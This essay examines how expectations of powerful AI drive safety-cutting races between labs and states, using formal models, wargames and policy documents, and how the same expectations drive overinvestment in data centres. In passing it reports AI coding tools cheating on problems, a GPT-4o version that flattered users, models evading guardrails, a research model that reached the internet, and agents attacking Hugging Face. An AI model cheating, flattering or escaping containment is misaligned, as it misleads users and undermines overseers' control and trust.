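*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

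A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means skill matters more. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is small a reckless team can beat a far more capable one.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won one race in n anyway, and it has now made those victories more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting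 until the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

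| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows only its own capability can be careful if it is strong, but will gamble if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Here Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up, and e measures how much each team minds a rival winning. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's AI is only 30% likely to be safe. If the top two teams are evenly matched, they take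 very few precautions.

This is in tension with Kreps's argument that states would be safer if they could see more of each other's progress. She was concerned with wars that start from a misjudgment, and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents, so openness might reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of accidents.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal (μ = 4, e = 0.5), the formulas give a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five. A larger group is more likely to include a very capable team, which can win without taking risks.

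Expectations enter the model mainly through e. People have much more reason to dread a rival's success if they think the first powerful AI will give its owner lasting control over everyone else than if they expect several companies to end up selling similar products. If five teams that know nothing about capability came to expect similar products, and e fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60% with the same technology. The model contains no dates, so a short timeline makes no difference unless it changes e or μ.

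### Expecting a prize and expecting a danger

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave two countries a simpler choice between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates sees its chance of coming first fall from one half to x. If its rival is holding back, a country gains by accelerating when

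(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes the left side 2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back. If c is 3, neither gains by accelerating as long as the other holds back. That would also be true with c at 1 if both countries came to think that being first was worth only 5.

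Believing that AI will be transformative can make both the prize and the danger seem larger. A government that is more impressed by the prize will speed up, but one that is more impressed by the danger may prefer mutual restraint, so expecting transformative AI does not by itself predict a race.

Restraint also depends on trust. If c is 3 and a country's rival is going to accelerate, the country gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by holding back, because the rival has already exposed both of them to the danger. So even a government that fully believes the warnings may race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need both a shared view of the risk and ways to check each other's behaviour.

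A second version of their game shows how a timeline can matter. Each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be a country's return when both hold back, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

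With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, the second bracket equals 1. If restraint yields 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone, the countries can hold back only if p is above five-sixths. With one round per year, this means they must expect AGI to take more than six years. Two governments that expect AGI in about three years would race, but they could hold back if they expected it in ten, even with the same prize and danger.

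This result depends on restraint bringing a country greater benefits than acceleration before AGI arrives. A country that accelerates may well gain more from better AI during that time, and in that case no timeline is long enough to make restraint stable in this version. But if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, restraint can survive when AGI seems distant and both countries gain more from mutual restraint than from racing each other.

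*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding a sudden "wonder weapon" or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' version repetition can make restraint easier. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

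These models all assume what the competitors believe. In Armstrong's model, the teams agree on how dangerous each shortcut is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, an assumption they list as a limitation. Root's dilemma requires each side to expect to do better by sabotage, whatever the other does. The models show what would follow from such beliefs, but provide no evidence about whether real governments hold them.

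### What players recommended in exercises

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise gives some idea of how people reason when told that a race is on. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. In the first of two turns, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company said it had crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked for government support. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the group advised the president on how to respond.

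The players who wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures were the ones who believed in a first-mover advantage, but how much time players thought was left also mattered. Players often called for more capital investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to let AI companies use sensitive or classified data.

Other players drew the opposite conclusion from the same scenario. They gave more weight to threats to humanity than to falling behind China, and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Abraham and colleagues' model would predict roughly this difference, since the first group was thinking mainly about A − B and the second mainly about c.

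The exercises in this series last two hours and involve 10 to 16 people, as Predd and colleagues explain in a report on another scenario. RAND chooses players for their careers and knowledge, and they need no preparation. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later identify the issues that decisions seemed to depend on. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. If the six runs of Two Moonshots were typical, about 80 people took part.

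That is a small group, and RAND did not choose it at random. No comparison group received a less urgent scenario, so the urgency may explain some of the players' willingness to take shortcuts. The organisers also prepared the courses of action that the players discussed, and different options might have led to different recommendations. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

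Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern from a separate exercise, Intelligence Rising. They drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years, and they list the destabilising effects of AI races among their main lessons. Here too, the rules of the game may have shaped the pattern as much as the players did.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

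Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers", including testing, evaluation and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. Officials were to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth said the department now treated such obstacles as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

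Under the memorandum, project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and the department will rank many of its AI projects by speed and impact. This gives officials more reason to worry about delays, because another month of testing will show up in the figures at once, while an accident it prevents will not. The projects include AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, where mistakes could kill people.

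"Imperfect alignment" is ambiguous. In AI safety, *alignment* means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, but in management it can mean agreement between the parts of an organisation. Hegseth does not define the word, and either meaning would fit the passage, which is about deploying AI quickly. The order to treat testing as a blocker is much clearer, so it is stronger evidence that the memorandum weakens safety.

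Hegseth's stated reason is a race in military AI. He expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade and points to how quickly commercial models are improving. The memorandum does not mention AGI or forecast when it might arrive, and its reasoning does not depend on AGI being possible. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that an expected military advantage can lead a government to loosen precautions, but weak evidence about the effect of short AGI timelines.

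The race Hegseth describes also differs from the ones in the models, where one competitor wins and the game ends, so a short delay can lose everything. Hegseth expects the military race to go on "for the foreseeable future" and says the United States is already ahead. In a long race, a military that adopts an AI model a month late loses a month's use of it. That might matter a great deal in wartime, but it is a weaker reason to skip a test than the prospect of losing permanently.

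Adopting new models quickly can also improve safety, because newer models may have fewer faults and an army that keeps using old ones keeps their known weaknesses. Statutory requirements still apply. The memorandum shows that the Pentagon gave officials permission to take more risk, but not how often they have used that permission or whether anyone has been hurt as a result.

### The June memorandum and testing

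On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive for all the national security agencies. It repeats the demand for speed, requiring agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to eliminate unnecessary barriers. But it also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them when something goes wrong.

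The directive gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and to write a strategy with baseline security practices. It also called for a plan that would include a test range for AI in national security, if money was available.

Commentators read it in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought the testing language departed from the administration's earlier guidance. He attributed the change partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded their guardrails, and partly to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. If he is right, the administration became more careful because of what AI had already done.

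In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the directive requires both speed and safeguards. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary testing of advanced models by a civilian standards body. The new approach brings testing inside the security agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

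The doubt about implementation matters most because the June directive did not abolish the Barrier Removal Board. The board could presumably waive some of the testing rules that the Pentagon writes to comply with the directive, since those rules would not be statutes. How much the directive protects anyone will depend on which document officials follow when a test would make them miss the 30-day target.

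### Testing and security at AI companies

AI companies face the same temptation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that rivalry was already making them cut corners in 2025. His first piece of evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. A company that writes such a clause expects that being the only cautious one might put it at too great a disadvantage.

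Testing times had also shortened. According to Brundage, the documents companies published with new models typically described external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months. He accepts that practice may have made testing quicker, but argues that better testing should also have caught more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems.

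In these examples, longer testing might have missed the same faults, and companies that release models more often may need to check fewer changes each time. Shorter testing doesn't show that executives were thinking about AGI, because competition to sell chatbots and pressure from investors also give companies reasons to release early. Abraham and colleagues cite a case where the motive is clearer, though it involves long hours rather than skipped tests. Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the race to AGI.

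Brundage writes that RAND experts had found the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out hackers backed by a capable state, while the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. If both estimates were right, states would be able to steal the most dangerous models before anyone could protect them. He also notes that OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023, that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google, and that Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers.

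Theft would make the race more dangerous. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team's capability is public, a leader with a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.6. If a theft cut its margin to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2. Spending on security can therefore give a leading company more time for testing, although a company focused only on its next release may see security work as a delay.

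A company can have weak security without cutting corners, since defending against a determined state is hard at any pace. Rivalry can even improve security, because the US government wants to stay ahead of China and so has a reason to keep American models from being stolen. The June directive told agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI, including by vetting staff and strengthening data centres.

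In a later case, which concerns containment, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. If Newport is right about why OpenAI ran them, the attacks are a closer example of an expectation weakening safety than anything in Brundage's chapter.

### When the same expectation makes people slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Amodei gave a short timeline as one reason for caution, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

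He faced pressure from a former employee as well as from forecasts. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* noted that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had left the industry a few days earlier, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the companies' new position as safety over growth, even at a cost. But calling for a slowdown is easy. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a player who intends to keep going would like the others to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that carrying out the agreement would be harder, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration. Amodei did ask for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules.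 Both could help companies trust each other, because a company that can check its rivals has less reason to assume that they are cheating.

Anthropic's safety policy is better evidence that expectations can lead to caution. It includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company can treat as met before it observes the speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. A company with the same models but lower expectations would not have met the threshold yet. How much this protects anyone depends on what Anthropic does differently as a result.

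In its main pause of 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as it prepared to rewrite its safety rules. The model's internet access explains the September pause more directly than Altman's endorsement of a slower pace eight days earlier.

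Expectations probably still affected how OpenAI responded. After the pause, it kept its frontier training entirely off the live internet and had its strongest models continually test the containment. These are burdensome precautions to take after a single case of limited access, and they make more sense if the company expects its next models to be much better at escaping containment.

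## Investment: how expected profits become overbuilding and losses

Companies racing to build transformative AI fund it partly with money from investors who expect large profits. If the profits are smaller or come later than expected, the money for data centres and chips has already been spent. Part of the loss can fall on people who never chose to invest in AI, including workers, pension savers and electricity customers.

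### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Suppose a firm will be worth $10 trillion if transformative AI arrives and $0.5 trillion if it does not. If investors put the chance of arrival at 10%, the firm is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = $1.45 trillion

If they lower the chance to 5%, it is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 = $0.975 trillion

The firm has lost a third of its value, although its products and customers have not changed. Each percentage point of probability that investors assign to transformative AI adds $95 billion to the firm's value, so a modest change in their expectations can move the price more than a bad year of sales.

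Delay has a similar effect. Investors who want a 10% annual return would value $10 trillion received in three years at about $7.5 trillion today, but the same sum received in ten years at $3.9 trillion. If the chance of arrival stays at 10%, moving the date from three years away to ten cuts the firm's value by 30%, from $1.20 trillion to $0.84 trillion.

A *bubble* is a rise in asset prices or investment that rests on expected profits well above what the evidence supports, and that reverses when those expectations fall. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of transformative AI, $1.45 trillion is a fair price for the firm, even though the buyer has a 90% chance of losing about two-thirds of the money. If the evidence supports only a 5% chance, the same price is almost 50% too high. In both cases, the most likely outcome is that transformative AI does not arrive and the firm is worth $0.5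 trillion. The outcome alone therefore cannot show whether there was a bubble, because a buyer can lose money after paying a fair price or make money after overpaying.

It is also hard to infer investors' beliefs from the price, because a 5% chance of $20 trillion is worth almost the same as a 10% chance of $10 trillion. A high price can be partly self-fulfilling, since it lets a company raise money cheaply and build capacity that earns real profits. Such a price may be reasonable while investors believe in it and still collapse if enough of them stop.

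For example, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the expected additions to US data-centre capacity in 2028. AI models were as capable as they had been the day before, and investors had changed their minds about politics and building permits rather than lost faith in transformative AI.

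Two weeks later, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and fell 8.5% the next day. The company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), but most Vanguard customers who manage their own accounts did not take part (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026).

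When shares fall, much of the loss is a transfer to those who sold at the higher price. Many of the people who lose money made no decision about AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. A pension fund that tracks the whole market now depends heavily on those seven.

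### From share prices to data centres

A high share price does more lasting damage when it leads companies to build things nobody turns out to need, because labour and materials are then wasted too. The five largest US cloud and data-centre companies (hyperscalers) raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate.

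Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers' planned AI projects total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, up from $8.2 trillion in a draft six months earlier. The newer total averages about 3.6% of US GDP a year, compared with about 2.4% for US railway building between 1865 and 1890 and about 0.8% for the telecoms boom around 2000. Developers may never build much of this, as plans are easy to announce and some depend on chips or power that may not be available.

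Competition gives companies a reason to build more than they would alone. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considers underinvesting a far greater risk for his company than overinvesting, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would use all its planned computing power profitably, but that he worried about the world's plans as a whole. Every company could expect to use its own computing power profitably, but if demand is limited, some will have built more than they can.

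In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter use firms' spending to estimate what they expect from AI. In their model, the increase in investment projected through 2027 fits a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They argue that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. The method can't show whether the firms' expectations are right.

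Companies could also build this much without expecting transformative AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, attributes the surge to both current and expected demand. Companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast, although in mid-2026 most firms used AI lightly or not at all. According to Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, does not think there is a bubble yet. He argues that today's models already drive real economic activity, and that the share prices of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft are low relative to earnings compared with their own past levels. His second point depends on those earnings lasting, and Nvidia's come from the same data-centre spending that is in question.

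Shareholders bear the first loss if a data centre stands idle, but the boom also imposes costs on other people while it lasts. Lael Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI's demand for capital raises the cost of finance and crowds out investment elsewhere. Furman's figures are consistent with this. Private investment outside data centres and computing and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories fell 22% in a year, adjusted for costs. But energy prices, tariffs or the end of earlier subsidies could explain some of the decline. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), found that demand from AI companies had also raised the prices of consumer electronics, which use some of the same memory chips.

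### Commitments made before the revenue exists

Companies often promise to buy computing power years before they need it. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

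Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At $17 billion a quarter, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. If it kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter within a year, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. At 10% a quarter, it would reach only $25 billion, and the commitments would equal about nine years of revenue.

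The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. These notes count as a liability that grows when the company's value rises, so the net loss mainly reflects higher expectations for the company.

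Long commitments make sense for a company that is confident of growing, because signing early saves money. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than computing power under long contracts. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in the coming year.

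If demand disappoints, Anthropic's shareholders lose first. Media reports before the listing suggested a value of $1.5–2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). That is 22 to 29 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so buyers were paying mostly for future growth. If Anthropic could not keep its promises, the loss would pass to the suppliers that had built data centres relying on those promises, and then to the suppliers' lenders.

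### Who holds the debt

Borrowing makes weak demand more dangerous, because a company must repay its lenders whether or not customers come. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The latter are promises to pay that accounting rules let companies leave out of their reported debts.

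Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes the financing of Meta's Hyperion data centre. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's $30 billion value. Meta has agreed to rent the site under five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029, but may leave when any of them ends. If it does, the venture will put the site up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum.

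So Meta keeps much of the risk, even though neither the future leases nor the guarantee counts as debt in its accounts. The arrangement costs Meta more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it like a fast-growing software company and might value it less if it reported so much debt.

The lenders are safe as long as Meta can pay. Without such a guarantee, they would be much more exposed to a fall in the site's value. If a $30 billion site with $27 billion of debt lost 30% of its value, it would sell for $21 billion. The owners would lose their whole investment, and the lenders would be $6 billion short.

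Some of those lenders invest other people's savings. IMF economists Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, including private credit in some cases. These funds and insurers also increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so they might all try to sell at once. A pension saver could lose money this way without owning shares in an AI company.

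### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records $10 billion in sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect spent $4 billion on a stake that it values at $10 billion. This may be an excellent investment, but the sale is not evidence that anyone outside the deal wants what the AI company sells. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its customer.

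Vamvakidis and Wu report on 14 such circular deals since 2023. In total, companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If one important recipient got into trouble, its suppliers' expected sales would fall, which would reduce the value of their shares and make the debt in these deals less secure. Similarly, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their own customers during the boom of the late 1990s, and lost much of the money when those customers went bankrupt.

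Such deals can also help a promising customer that has no credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic could not have financed large infrastructure on their own, and in practice relied on the hyperscalers' credit. But investors may count the resulting sales as independent signs of demand and raise their expectations further.

### Power plants built for a forecast

A data centre needs a great deal of electricity, and utilities have to plan for it years ahead. A campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much as 170,000 average US households, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. At that rate, the 183 gigawatts of capacity he expects by 2032 would use about as much as 155 million households, more than the United States has.

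Local rules determine who pays for new power plants if the data centres they were meant to supply never open. Many US utilities are regulated monopolies that recover the cost of approved plants from their customers over decades. Suppose a utility needs $200 million a year to pay for a new plant and expects data centres to cover half. If they never open, the utility may try to charge its other customers the missing $100 million, which would be $100 a year for each of a million households. Regulators can refuse, in which case the utility's shareholders bear the loss. Where generators compete to sell power, the owner of the unneeded plant usually bears the loss, and the surplus may make electricity cheaper.

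Electricity customers can also pay for forecast data centres before anyone builds them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, based on its forecast of electricity demand. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor later estimated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for more than half of the total cost. The part due to data centres that may never open is an expectation harm, while the rest of the data centres' share is a cost of the technology itself.

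Contracts can move this risk back to the companies that make the forecasts. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This gives developers a reason not to exaggerate their forecasts. Such a rule protects households even if the demand doesn't arrive, but only while the developer remains solvent.

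### If the spending stopped

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom had helped the US economy by the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which creates little work in the United States. The stock market boom also encourages people to spend more because they feel richer. With that effect included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman left out productivity gains from AI, which he considers small and debatable so far.

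If both the construction and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to the model's estimates. Some builders, electricians and shop workers would lose their jobs, but there would be no recession.

Van Nieuwerburgh is much more pessimistic. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. In his March draft he points out that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025. The two economists are partly answering different questions. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is AI spending's share of total growth, while Furman asks what would have happened without that spending, allowing for imports and for the lower interest rates that would have encouraged other investment.

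Furman's method seems better suited to estimating what a reversal would cost, but his model may understate that cost. He warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. A wave of defaults or forced sales would affect the economy through that system.

Central banks and the IMF take that possibility seriously without predicting it. In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu counted an AI-driven fall in markets among three key risks. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to spread trouble from one area to another. Nasdaq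 companies had just lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that damage to other markets was limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

Governments might also find it harder to respond than in earlier crises, because public debts and borrowing costs are already high. In the IMF's stress test of a severe downturn with several causes, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their required levels of capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

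Signs of whether the spending is paying off should appear before any crash. In July, Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, listed four things to watch, all of which he thought were still unresolved: how fully companies use the data centres, how much cash they generate, whether markets can absorb the debt, and whether the sites get power. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly, but the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record on 5 November.

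### Losing money on a technology that works

British railways in the 1840s were a success by most measures, but many of their investors earned poor returns. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Between 1845 and 1847 Parliament approved more than 8,000 miles of new line, when the existing network was only about 2,400 miles long. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

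The number of train passengers about doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew to about two and a half times its 1845 length, so the average mile of track carried roughly a fifth fewer passengers. Investors had judged the technology correctly but overestimated how much each line would earn once so many others existed.

Paying in instalments made things worse for railway investors. Buyers of new shares usually put down a small deposit and owed the rest as the company built its line. Many instalments came due during the financial crisis of 1847, after share prices had fallen, and some investors had to sell other shares to pay them. Anthropic's purchase commitments carry a similar risk, because the payments will come due whatever its revenue is by then.

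AI could disappoint investors in the same way even if it transforms the economy. Competing companies may offer similar models and cut their prices until most of the benefit goes to customers. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, a small amount next to the $5.4 billion increase. Profits may also take longer to arrive than lenders are willing to wait. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) recalled that electricity did little for manufacturers until they were willing to redesign their factories around it.

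### What remains after a bust

Britain's railways remained in use after their shareholders lost money. Several technology executives quoted by Kiplinger make the same point about AI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recalled that biotech investors in the 1990s lost money as a group, but that the companies they funded produced some life-saving drugs. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that railways and internet fibre became more valuable, in most cases, than even their promoters had expected. He acknowledged that many of the companies that built them took on too much debt and went out of business.

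This argument is weaker for AI because so much of the money is spent on chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, whereas track and tunnels can last for generations. If demand came six years late, the computing equipment would have lost most of its value. The $2.6 billion of building and power infrastructure would remain, less the cost of refitting the building for newer equipment. Rapid technical progress could make the chips obsolete even sooner.

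A shortfall in demand at today's prices would be less wasteful than a delay. Bankrupt owners would sell or rent out their nearly new chips cheaply, and universities and start-ups could use them at once. Older chips can also keep running less demanding models, and may keep much of their value if new ones are scarce. Some of what companies have built, such as trained models, better chip designs and connections to the electricity grid, does not depend on the chips surviving.

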